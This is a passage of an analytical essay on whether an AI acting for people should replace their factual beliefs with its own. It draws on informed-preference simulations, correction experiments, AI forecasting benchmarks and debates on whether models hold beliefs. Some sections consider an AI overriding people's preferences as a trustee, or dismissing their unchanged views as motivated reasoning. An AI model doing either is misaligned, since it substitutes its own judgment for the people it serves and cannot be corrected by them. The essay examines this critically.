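The political scientist Scott Althaus developed the best-known simulations because he worried about opinion polls. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), he explains that most people know little about politics but will give a pollster an opinion on almost anything. Political knowledge is also unevenly spread, so polls may represent some groups' interests better than others'.

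One could count only the answers of people who seem informed, but they differ from everyone else in income, education and many other ways. One could also bring a representative group together and teach them about the issues, as the political scientist James Fishkin does in his "deliberative polls". Althaus thought a few days of teaching was too little, because well-informed people have also learned how to make sense of new information.

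*The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij 2022) sets out Althaus's alternative in three steps. First, researchers survey people on which policies they favour, test their political knowledge with questions such as who the Speaker of the House is and which party controls Congress, and record characteristics such as age, income, education, religion and party. Second, they use a statistical model to estimate how a person's chance of favouring a policy depends on their test score and these characteristics. Third, they raise everyone's score to the maximum, leave the other characteristics unchanged, and use the model to recalculate each person's chance. The average of the new figures is the informed public's support for the policy.

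Suppose Ana's village runs such a survey about the flood barrier, and Ana says no to the barrier and gets four of the six questions right. The model gives people like her a 20% chance of supporting it, which is odds of one to four. In the standard model for yes-or-no answers, each extra correct answer multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. If each one doubles the odds, two more correct answers bring Ana to even odds, or 50%. The simulation then counts her as half a vote for the barrier.

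The model compares people who share Ana's background but know different amounts, rather than just giving her the opinions of the best-informed villagers. The economist Bryan Caplan, who likes the method, adds on Econlib that it can also let knowledge affect groups differently, in case knowing more makes rich people keener on markets and poor people less keen.

Across all of Althaus's survey questions, public support for a policy shifted by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The average shift for an individual was larger, at 12.8 points, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out in the public total. For example, if one person's chance of supporting a tax rises from 40% to 55% and another's falls from 60% to 50%, they move by an average of 12.5 points, but their average support rises by only 2.5 points.

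The simulated public was less conservative about the environment and equal rights, but more conservative about morality and the limits of government. On nearly half of the questions about how government should work, the correction changed which answer the public as a whole preferred.

An AI acting for one person at a time would have less to change. If someone's chance of supporting a policy falls by 12.8 points, from 70% to 57.2%, they still probably support it.

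### Letting simulated votes decide

Ahlstrom-Vij proposes using these simulations to decide elections, and calls the system modelled democracy. Each voter would have a long interview about their preferences and take a knowledge test instead of marking a ballot. A model would then estimate how they would have voted if fully informed, and those simulated votes would determine the result. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks the system could meet Estlund's requirement that political authority be acceptable to all reasonable people, because everybody would still take part. The paper presents the idea as worth investigating rather than ready to use.

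Ahlstrom-Vij's example is the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, in which 48.1% voted to remain. A 2017 survey asked 2,194 people how they had voted and gave them six knowledge questions. Ahlstrom-Vij dropped two of the questions because they were too easy and fitted the model to the 1,467 people with complete answers. Among them, support for Remain rose from 49.4% to 54.5% when the model gave everyone the top score.

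Other simulations suggest that better-informed voters would only occasionally change election results. The political scientist Larry Bartels simulated six US presidential elections and found that informed voters would not have changed the winner of any of them. Similar studies found that informed voters would probably have changed the result in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones, where there were more parties to choose from.

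Ahlstrom-Vij defends overriding actual votes by arguing that a person's real preferences are the ones they would have if they were better informed. Suppose someone votes for a policy that cuts immigration because they think this will help the economy, then learns that immigration tends to help the economy. They will regret their vote more deeply than they would regret a stranger's vote for the same policy. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks they regret it more because they acted against what they themselves really wanted.

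This describes that voter well, and the voter is in much the same position as Fred with his two boxes. But we know which of the voter's beliefs was false and that the voter supported the policy because of it. The simulation identifies neither of these things for Ana. It raises her score on questions about politicians and estimates that people like her would then be more likely to support the barrier. She can't check the correction or argue with it, and she may never come to regret anything. Belief replacement is more demanding because the AI has to specify which probability it is changing, but that also makes its reasoning easier to challenge.

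The simulation also needs many people. Ahlstrom-Vij wouldn't use a reasonably complex model for an electorate of fewer than about 1,000, so the simulation couldn't help an AI that acts only for Ana and Ben.

### What a knowledge score might stand for

The simulation assumes that if two people have the same background but different scores, knowledge explains any difference in what they want, which may be wrong. Caplan points out that people who know a lot about reptiles buy more reptiles, but mostly because people who like reptiles learn about them. He thinks this is less of a problem in politics, since few people study trade policy for fun. But some people learn about politics because they already care about a cause, so their scores partly measure how much they care.

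People with the same age, income and party can also have different values, and those values may correlate with knowledge. As a robustness check, Ahlstrom-Vij repeats the referendum simulation with different variables held constant, and the results show how much this could matter.

| What the model holds constant | Simulated support for Remain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 55.7% | +6.3 points |
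| Demographics, party and union membership | 54.5% | +5.1 points |
| The same, plus authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% | +2.5 points |

Three questions measured authoritarian attitudes: whether young people have enough respect for traditional British values, whether the death penalty is right for some crimes, and whether criminals deserve stiffer sentences. Comparing people who gave similar answers halves the effect of knowledge, so about half of the original shift may be due to differences in people's values.

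Ahlstrom-Vij prefers not to control for authoritarian attitudes because people may be born with a tendency towards authoritarianism that develops only in some environments. If being informed early in life can keep that tendency from developing, controlling for these attitudes hides part of the effect of knowledge. Including these attitudes in an average of several models would still be acceptable.

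That may be right about what makes people vote as they do. But if learning more would make someone less authoritarian, it would change their values as well as their beliefs. Belief replacement is supposed to keep values as they are, so for that purpose the smaller figure seems more relevant. (It could still be too small, since some people may support the death penalty only because they wrongly think it prevents murders.)

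Whoever chooses the controls therefore decides what counts as the same person with better information. A model that holds nothing constant describes an average informed citizen, who may have little in common with Ana, while one that holds all her attitudes constant leaves nothing for knowledge to change. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging the results of all the reasonable models, which for the three above gives Remain about 54%. But somebody still has to decide which models are reasonable, and an unscrupulous designer could try thousands and keep the one that gave the desired result. A reader called this risk "conceptual gerrymandering" in a comment on Cardiff University's *How to vote well* (2019), where Ahlstrom-Vij had presented the idea to a general audience.

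The findings about poor people are especially hard to interpret. Caplan quotes Robert Erikson, a political scientist unconvinced by Althaus, as saying that full information would make the public less keen on redistribution and would change poor people's views the most. Poor people may misjudge which policies would help them. Another possible explanation is that poor people who get top marks on a politics test are unusual. Some may be students or people between jobs who expect to be well off in a few years, in which case the model would be attributing their opinions to people with no such prospects.

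Estlund raised a general version of this worry, that some unknown bias may go along with knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that we can't be certain any voting system is free of unknown bias, so an objection based on the mere possibility would rule out all of them. This is a fair answer when no one can name the bias, but authoritarian attitudes are a specific candidate, and controlling for them halved the effect.

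### Telling people the facts

Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who learns a fact. The two groups then have the same values on average, so any later difference between them comes from the fact. Immigration is a useful topic because many people are badly wrong about it. John Sides and Jack Citrin found that Americans on average thought 28% of the population was born abroad, when the real figure was 12%. They also found that people with more accurate estimates had more positive views of immigration. A simulation like Althaus's would predict from this correlation that correcting everyone's estimate would make the public more favourable to immigration.

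Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested whether correct information changes people's views on immigration in seven survey experiments over 11 years. They told some people the correct figure for the immigrant share of the population, usually by asking whether they had heard a news story that reported it. People learned from this. In one experiment, which Sides describes on Good Authority, estimates fell by six points among those who saw the figure and by 11 points among those who guessed first and were then explicitly corrected. But their views on whether to increase or reduce immigration didn't consistently change.

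The effects in individual experiments went in both directions, so anyone who saw only one experiment could have drawn the wrong conclusion. A 2016 draft of the paper reports four of the experiments, which measured support for restricting immigration on a five-point scale. Compared with people who only guessed the figure, those who got a correction in 2006 were 0.24 points more in favour of restrictions. In 2008, people who read the figure were 0.29 points less in favour. Two surveys in 2010 found increases in support of 0.23 and 0.04 points.

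The simulation's prediction therefore fails here. People with accurate estimates do have different preferences, but correcting other people's estimates doesn't give them those preferences. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people may dislike immigration for other reasons and then give a high estimate because it fits their dislike.

Other facts may matter more than the number of immigrants. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020) gave Americans five statistics: the share of immigrants in the population, the share who are in the country illegally, and how many immigrants are unemployed, in prison or unable to speak English. Participants had overestimated all five. The first experiment had 1,193 participants and the second had 802, most of whom answered the questions again four weeks later.

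The table shows how far seeing the statistics moved people towards more favourable views, compared with people who didn't see them. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary.

| | Beliefs related to the statistics | Policy preferences |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Second experiment | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Second experiment, four weeks later | 0.21 | 0.12 |

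In the first experiment, the change in beliefs was as large as 70% of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The change in policy preferences was less than 9% of the gap and too small to distinguish from zero. Four weeks later, the effect on beliefs had shrunk. The effect on preferences was a little larger and could now be distinguished from zero, but the increase could have been due to chance.

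These averages combine different results for the two parties. When Grigorieff and colleagues pooled the two experiments, Republicans' policy preferences moved by about 0.16 standard deviations and Democrats' hardly moved. Democrats already had favourable views, so they had less room to change.

The figures for "beliefs" also include some value judgments. One of the statements people rated was that there are too many immigrants in the country, which depends both on how many there are and on how many someone thinks there should be. In separate surveys in the US and other countries, people who were told the true share of immigrants became much less likely to agree that there were too many, but their policy preferences stayed the same.

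### A heating law and a gun control quiz

Germany passed a law in 2023 to phase out oil and gas heating. It was unpopular, and many people, including the minister responsible, blamed poor communication. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann (2025), in *Public Support for Environmental Regulation*, tested that explanation with 2,668 German homeowners and landlords. Some read a short, balanced summary of the law's deadlines, fines and subsidies, and then everyone took a 12-question quiz on the law.

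People who hadn't read the summary got 6.2 answers right on average, when guessing would have given them 6. Those who read the full summary got about one more right. Neither their agreement that the law was sensible (−0.04 on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.14) nor their own heating plans changed measurably. By comparison, people who ranked the environment as the government's top priority rated the law 0.87 points higher than others did.

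One extra correct answer is a small gain in knowledge. Someone who knew everything on the quiz would get about six more right than the average homeowner, and if each answer raised support by even a tenth of a point, the total would be noticeable. But among people who saw no summary, those who knew more about the law neither supported it more nor opposed it more. Althaus's method would therefore have predicted almost no change in support, and the experiment found almost none.

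Dertwinkel-Kalt and Grossmann conclude that opposition to the law comes from different preferences rather than a lack of information. Their experiment supports this for information about the law's details, but it didn't test information about the law's consequences. Opinion was evenly split on whether the law was good for the climate, with 38% on each side, and those who thought it was good were much more likely to call it sensible. The summary included no information about emissions, which would have been the most relevant information here because belief replacement is mostly about consequences.

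The most encouraging recent result for belief replacement is about gun control. In *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* (2025), Stagnaro and Amsalem note that earlier evidence linking knowledge to more extreme views was only correlational, so they tested the effect directly. The study gave people an incentive to learn a variety of facts about the issue, according to a reviewer quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025). Participants moved towards more moderate policy views, and the effect was still there a month later, according to Hebrew University's *Bridging Political Debates* (2025).

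Unlike in the other studies, people in this one had a reason to learn the material instead of just reading it. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) cites it as part of a growing body of research in which people usually change their political views in the direction of the evidence. The experiments are consistent with facts mattering, but they show that it is hard to predict which facts will matter and that a fact can be closely tied to a preference without causing it.

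### Why beliefs can change when preferences don't

A factual belief may never have been the reason for the preference. This seems to best explain the experiments on the number of immigrants. If people wanted less immigration because they thought there were so many immigrants, those who overestimated the most should have changed their minds the most. In their draft, Hopkins and colleagues found no sign of this among 671 people who had guessed the number. The explanation also fits what owners said about the heating law. Those who planned to keep oil or gas mostly said that their current system worked well and that replacing it would be expensive, and knowing the law's deadlines changes neither.

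The change in beliefs may also be too small to affect the choice. If a warning raises Ana's estimate of the chance of a flood from 5% to 9%, she is still right to refuse the barrier because her break-even point is 10%. Ben's is 50%, so his estimate can change a lot without affecting his choice. A survey would record that both learned something but wanted the same thing as before, although neither reasoned badly.

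This could explain much of the result with the five statistics. In the first experiment, policy preferences moved about a fifth as far as beliefs. That ratio is plausible if people's beliefs about immigrants are only one of several reasons for their policy views. An effect that small is hard to distinguish from zero with about 1,200 participants.

Opposing effects can also cancel out. Among the German homeowners, those who knew about the fines approved of the law slightly less, while those who knew about the subsidies approved of it slightly more. These are only correlations, but they show how a balanced summary could change many people's minds without changing average approval.

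The explanation most favourable to belief replacement is motivated reasoning, in which people look for ways to keep a conclusion they already like. On this view, the corrected fact does undermine someone's preference, but they find another reason to keep it. Cultural cognition is one form of this. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) looked for it directly in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, an experiment with 962 Americans.

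Researchers told all participants that 8.6% of white Americans received food stamps, then asked them to guess the figure for Mexican immigrants and to say what share of those immigrants should be allowed to receive them. Some participants then learned that the real figure was 15.15%. Those of them who had guessed too high lowered their estimates but didn't become more favourable to immigration. They also didn't become more worried about its cultural effects, as they might have if they had been looking for a new reason to oppose it.

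Rovelo and colleagues did find signs that people changed their standards after being corrected. Among those who had overestimated the most, people who didn't get the correction thought that about 43% of Mexican immigrants should be allowed food stamps, while those who got it said about 34%. Someone who lowers both their estimate of how many immigrants use welfare and the share they consider acceptable can go on thinking that immigrants use too much.

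This evidence is weak. The researchers hadn't planned to look at the biggest overestimators separately, and among everyone who had guessed too high, the drop was under three points and could easily have been due to chance. People might also have given lower numbers without changing their standard. Someone who thinks that people in need should get food stamps, and who learns that only 15% of Mexican immigrants receive them, might conclude that fewer are in need than they had thought and give a lower number for that reason.

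Grigorieff and colleagues found that good news about immigrants changed Republicans' beliefs and policy preferences more than Democrats', even though Republicans had the most reason to resist it. Motivated reasoning would predict the opposite. It surely happens, but the simpler explanations seem to account for more of the results in the immigration experiments.

### What an AI would have to get right

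Suppose a man thinks that 28% of people in the US are immigrants, and he wants the government to admit fewer. An AI that acts for him knows the figure is 12%. It infers from what he has said that he is comfortable with anything up to 20%, so it supports keeping immigration at current levels on his behalf. In Hopkins and colleagues' experiments, people who were told the correct figure mostly kept the same preferences. If he is like them, the AI has replaced his preference with one he wouldn't hold even after accepting the fact.

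The AI is right about the number of immigrants, but it misjudges the man's values by wrongly taking that number to be his reason. Learning more about immigration would not correct this mistake.

When a person's preference stays the same after a factual correction, the right response depends on why. If the fact was never their reason, the AI should leave the preference alone. If the correction is too small to matter, an AI that knows their utilities well will work that out, as it would with Ben. If they are reasoning backward from the conclusion they want, a defender of belief replacement can say that the AI's answer fits their values better than their own does.

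But these cases look the same from the outside, because in each the man accepts the figure and doesn't change his mind. An AI that trusts its own model of him is likely to blame motivated reasoning whenever he doesn't react as it predicted, and then nothing he says could show that the model was wrong.

One way to tell the cases apart is to ask him, before giving him the figure, whether he would still want less immigration if it were 12%. If he says yes, the number isn't his reason. If he says no, then learns that it is 12% and still wants less, he may be changing his standard to keep his conclusion, or he may have thought of something new. The AI can ask him which.

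An AI that acts for many people could also test its predictions before acting on them. Suppose it acts for 10,000 people and predicts that learning a corrected fact would change what 3,000 of them want. It could give the fact to 500 people chosen at random, including about 150 it expects to change, and ask all 500 what they want before and after. If only 15 of the 150 change their minds, the AI should not assume that the other 2,850 would. It should check who changed as well as how many, because it could predict the right number of changes and be wrong about who makes them.

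An AI acting as a trustee might go ahead despite such a result, on the grounds that it knows people's interests better than they do. But it couldn't claim to be doing what they would want if they knew the facts, because 135 of the 150 people it expected to change their minds would have heard the fact and still wanted the same thing as before.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from divisive political questions, where people have many reasons for their views and little to gain from getting the facts right. Practical choices may be different. Caplan suspects that people who understood financial markets better would put much more of their money into index funds, which track the market. Investors usually choose a fund for the return they expect, so correcting that expectation is more likely to change what they want. But Caplan warns that even if the average investor would switch, some wouldn't,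 however much they knew. A government that sets one policy for everybody only needs to know how the public as a whole would change, but an AI that invests for each person separately has to know which people would switch.

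## How accurate AI systems' beliefs are

An AI that perfectly understands the values of the people it acts for can still make them worse off if its factual beliefs are wrong. Replacing their beliefs with its own requires the AI's probabilities to be better than theirs for making decisions. Forecasting tests measure something similar but not identical.

### What makes one forecast better than another

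Suppose a hundred villages each have their own Ana and Ben, with the same possible losses and the same barrier available. The chance of a flood this year is 5% in 50 sheltered villages and 25% in 50 exposed ones. A barrier breaks even when the chance of a flood is one in six, so on average it saves an exposed village 10 units but loses a sheltered one 14.

A forecaster who knows only the average rate could put the chance of a flood at 15% for every village. About 15 of the hundred villages flood, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But 15% is below the one-in-six threshold for building, so nobody builds, and the exposed villages lose a total saving of 500 units. The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event is more likely.

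The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Forecasters who want the best score should report what they believe.

In these villages, four forecasters would do as follows.

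| Forecaster | Sheltered villages | Exposed villages | Brier score | Barriers built | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the average rate everywhere | 15% | 15% | 0.1275 | None | 0 |
| Gets both rates right | 5% | 25% | 0.1175 | 50, all in exposed villages | 500 |
| Exaggerates the contrast | 0% | 60% | 0.18 | 50, all in exposed villages | 500 |
| Is 15 points too high everywhere | 20% | 40% | 0.14 | 100 | −200 |

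The forecaster who exaggerates has the worst score but saves as much as the one who gets both rates right, because 0% and 60% are on the correct sides of one in six. The forecaster who is 15 points too high has a better score than the exaggerator but does more harm than someone who knows only the average, because 20% is on the wrong side of one in six.

The score still matters, because an AI makes many decisions with different break-even points. The exaggerating forecaster would also build Ben a wall that is worth having only if the chance of a flood is above 50%. Suppose an unprotected flood costs 1 and barriers are on sale at every price from 0 to 1. Someone who puts the chance of a flood at *p* buys every barrier that costs less than *p*. If no flood comes, they have wasted that money, which averages *p*²/2 over the whole range of prices. If a flood comes, they have missed the net savings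 from the barriers they didn't buy, which average (1 − *p*)²/2. Either way, the average loss is half the Brier score. So the score suits an AI whose decisions nobody can list in advance, but it can be misleading about any one of them.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared six language models with a forecaster who gives the average rate for every question. The questions came from the betting site Polymarket, and the models couldn't search the web. On questions that closed after mid-2025, the average rate scored 0.216 and four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Newer versions did no better than older ones. Li and colleagues consider the gain over the average rate marginal in practice, but its value depends on the decision. In the hundred villages, an improvement of 0.01 was worth 500 units.

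### Tests against crowds and top forecasters

AI systems are much more accurate when they can look things up. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for a small group of unusually skilled forecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an earlier round the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

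*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives more recent scores on the test's own scale, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning a little over 61. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each event that happened and a 31.1% chance to each that didn't, so even the best are much closer to guessing than to certainty.

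The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. It warns that this adjustment grows less reliable over time. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that many questions concern weather, sports or financial data, where quick access to data helps more than judgment. It also objects that developers enter so many systems that one may eventually beat the human score by luck.

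In FutureEval, a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters and a large number of AI bots answer the same questions over the same months. Metaculus hides the professionals' answers so the bots can't copy them. The newest results are in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December 2026. A score of zero means the bot team and the professionals did equally well.

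| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. Bots also do well in open contests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems, but the standings are public.

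Prediction markets, which combine the views of many traders, set a harder standard for models without web access. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about questions from Manifold, a play-money market. The models were substantially less accurate than the market, even when Douven used the market's price from the date each model's training data ended. Douven also found that the most capable models scored 35.8% better than small ones partly because they had seen some of the answers in training. On questions that closed after every model's training data ended, the advantage fell to 8.9%.

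A study of about a million questions and contracts, which EconoTimes describes in *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, found that crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some areas where the stakes were highest. An AI could have similar biases that would not be visible in a good overall score.

Most principals are ordinary people, so for belief replacement it matters more how AI systems compare with ordinary people than with superforecasters. A specialised system has a clear advantage over ordinary people. Going by Harford's figures, a general-purpose assistant might not, though this is changing quickly. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general models were about six months behind the specialised ones and would match top humans by the end of the year.

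All these tests also use public questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. A good researcher can find most of the information relevant to these questions. Ana is worse than a superforecaster at answering them, but she may know things about her own river that nobody has written down. To justify replacing her belief about floods, a designer should compare the AI's flood forecasts with those of people who live beside the rivers.

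### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Most people would probably use a general-purpose model to act for them, and some of these models often guess when they don't have the answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this as a "hallucination rate". In November 2026, at maximum effort, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was 11% in October, up from 4% for the model before it.

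A model can answer many questions correctly and still often guess wrongly when it should decline to answer. Astra had the second-highest factual accuracy on the same test. Suppose one model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, and declines to answer the others. It gives about 24 wrong answers, so 72% of its answers are right. Another model answers only 50 correctly but guesses wrongly on just 11% of the rest. It gives five or six wrong answers, so 90% of its answers are right. Someone who has to act on whatever answer they get may be better off with the second model, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

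These rates count answers, not the probabilities the AI assigns to them, so they are indirect evidence about belief replacement. A guess does little harm if the AI gives it a 40% chance of being right and acts accordingly. Suppose an AI is handling Ben's voter registration and guesses that the deadline is the 20th, when it is the 10th. If it treats the guess as a fact and waits until the 15th, Ben can't vote. An AI that treated the date as uncertain could look up the deadline or register him today.

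Tests in which models give probabilities provide more direct evidence. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from the betting site Kalshi, and mostly did worse than they would have by always predicting the average rate. In Li and colleagues' own test, the four Claude models scored between 0.165 and 0.219 on political questions. The worst score is no better than the score from predicting the average rate across all topics, though it comes from only 64 questions.

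Overconfidence can also change a decision. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of a flood, but the AI lowers its estimate to 5% because floods are unlikely. It then leaves the barrier unbuilt, and Ana and Ben lose 4 units on average. If the evidence had supported 10%, they would have lost nothing from the same exaggeration.

### Questions that nobody can score

A forecast of whether the river will flood this year can be scored within a year. But before building a barrier, the AI also needs to know how much the barrier would help. The example has so far assumed that the barrier stops every flood. If it stopped only some, then with the AI's 25% chance of a flood, the expected benefit would be 30 units multiplied by the share of floods it stops. That covers the cost of 20 units only if the barrier stops at least two-thirds of floods. If it stops half, building it loses 5 units on average,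 even if the 25% forecast is accurate.

A question like "If the village builds the barrier, how much damage will there be next year?" is a conditional forecast, which people can score only if the village builds it. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, but couldn't tell whether it was better or worse than an average smart person.

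Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what effect a decision would have. Alexander's example is a forecast that the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. They might win *because* the economy is already bad, so the forecast could be right without showing that voting for them does any harm. Hanson's betting markets have the same problem, since traders may read a decision to build the barrier as bad news about the river.

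The AI needs a causal estimate, the difference between what happens with the barrier and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same village in the same year. Alexander suggests that an AI could make separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and then compare those that differ only in the decision. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works.

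The institute's researchers plan to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again, which lets them score each forecast against a true answer. Forecasting skill in the game might not carry over to flood barriers or tax policy, although Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting might be similar in the game and the real world.

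Governments can run trials when they have enough similar cases, for example by choosing at random which of a hundred villages get barriers first, but they cannot do this for a new constitution or a war. An AI's actions can also hide its mistakes. If it closes a school because it expects an outbreak and no outbreak follows, it is unclear whether the closure prevented the outbreak or there was never going to be one.

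An AI's record on other questions may still be the best guide available, but accuracy on one kind of question doesn't always carry over to another, even when both kinds resolve. Alexander notes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, and it did. People discovered this weakness because the questions resolved, but a similar weakness in estimates of policies' effects could go unnoticed for decades.

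### Why one model's mistakes don't cancel out

When many people estimate the same thing, some guess too high and others too low. Douven explains that averaging cancels these errors, as long as they are partly independent, and keeps the information that people share. If a thousand villagers each misjudge the chance of a flood by about 20 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average will typically be off by 0.6 points.

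Real people's errors are only partly independent, since neighbours read the same news and remember the same floods. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two villagers' errors, the average is typically off by about 6 points. Douven adds that a crowd's advantage over a randomly chosen member is often modest. Still, an AI typically off by 8 points could be far more accurate than any one villager but less accurate than their average. Asking the AI a thousand times wouldn't help, because every copy has the same bias.

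Shared errors matter even when nobody is averaging anything. Suppose a thousand villages each decide about their own barrier, and each has an independent 20% chance of getting it wrong. About 200 will go wrong every time. If they all use one AI that gets such decisions wrong only 5% of the time, the average falls to 50. But if the AI's error comes from something the decisions have in common, such as a bad rainfall model, then all thousand villages go wrong together 5% of the time, and none do the rest of the time.

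The villages might reasonably accept this, since they lose much less on average. But a relief fund that can rescue 200 villages may not be able to rescue a thousand. The error would also be harder to notice if every village followed the same estimate, because people couldn't compare villages that built with villages that didn't.

Using several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Li and colleagues found that the squared errors of their six models had an average correlation of 0.62 on questions that closed after mid-2025, up from 0.42 on older ones, mainly because the Claude models gave similarly cautious answers. Part of this correlation may be harmless, because an event that surprises everyone produces large errors in every forecaster, human or AI. Still, a village that consulted two Claude models would not get two fully independent opinions.

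Combining well-chosen models can improve accuracy. In the spring 2026 FutureEval contest, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten top bots scored around −2. Adding many more bots reduced accuracy. Wilson reports that in the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. The weak bots' errors evidently don't cancel out, so including them makes the combined answer less accurate.

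### Whether language models have beliefs at all

An AI can replace people's beliefs with its own only if it has beliefs, and Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models have none. They describe a model's output as a random walk through a huge network of possible words, in which each step depends on the text so far and on patterns in the training data. They argue that nothing in this process separates true continuations from false ones, so a model is right only when the patterns in its text happen to match the facts or when an outside source constrains it. In their view, larger models become more fluent without coming closer to knowledge, and connecting a model to a search engine makes it "more convincing rather than more knowing".

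People, by contrast, form beliefs through experience, which also corrects them. Ben has seen the culvert fill up and has had water in his barn, while a model has only read about such things. Quattrociocchi and colleagues worry that fluent answers give people the feeling of knowing something when nobody has weighed the evidence. If they are right, belief replacement would swap Ana's judgment for an answer that involved no judgment.

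One reply is that belief replacement requires only accurate numbers that guide what the AI does, not beliefs in this sense. Sailors are right to prefer a tide table to their own guesses, even though the table has no beliefs. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes a similar disagreement among philosophers about what makes someone an authority on a subject. Some require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, while others require only that it be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange favours the second view, arguing that some AI systems already seem to serve as authorities and that this counts against any definition that excludes them.

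The forecasting results support this reply. A system predicting future events can't be copying the answers from its training data. ForecastBench also scores accuracy, not how convincing an answer sounds, and its leading system relies heavily on search. However these systems work internally, their forecasts are accurate enough to match those of superforecasters on many questions. This makes the claim that models lack beliefs less important for deciding whether to use their forecasts, though it doesn't refute the claim.

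An AI's probabilities also have to be consistent with each other. If it answers 25% when asked the chance of a flood and 60% when asked the chance of no flood, it has no single probability to put in place of Ana's. Its actions must also match the figures it reports. A model might answer "25%" when asked but plan as though a flood were certain, and its forecasting record would then be no guide to its decisions. The forecasting contests score only the reported figure, so someone would have to test separately whether the model acts on it.

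People who accept an AI as an authority must still decide how much weight to give its answers. On one view, if the AI reliably outperforms them, they should adopt its answer and set their own reasons aside, because mixing those in would only make the result less accurate. Lange disagrees, arguing that people should add the AI's answer to their own reasons. By default they should defer to a system with a well-established advantage, but they should hold back if the question is outside the area where the system has been tested, if it makes systematic errors, if an equally reliable source disagrees, or if they have evidence the AI probably didn't consider.

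A barrier's effect on flood damage will often meet the first of these conditions, and Ben's knowledge of the culvert meets the last. An AI that applies belief replacement can account for both by being less certain about the barrier's effect and asking Ben what he has seen. But it is then the AI that decides whether a condition applies, rather than the person, as in Lange's account. If the AI doesn't know about the culvert, it has no particular reason to ask him.

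## Experiments with AI systems that decide for people

Researchers have hardly tested belief replacement in its pure form, which combines people's own utilities with an AI's probabilities. They have tested a looser version, in which a language model votes on someone's behalf, either as a delegate, voting as that person would, or as a trustee, voting for what it judges would be good for them. Other studies examine how assistants that people already use respond when a user has the facts wrong.

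### Delegates and trustees

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models both as delegates, who follow the opinions of the people they represent, and as trustees, who use their own judgment. Edmund Burke made the classic case for trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgment for their opinion would be betraying them.

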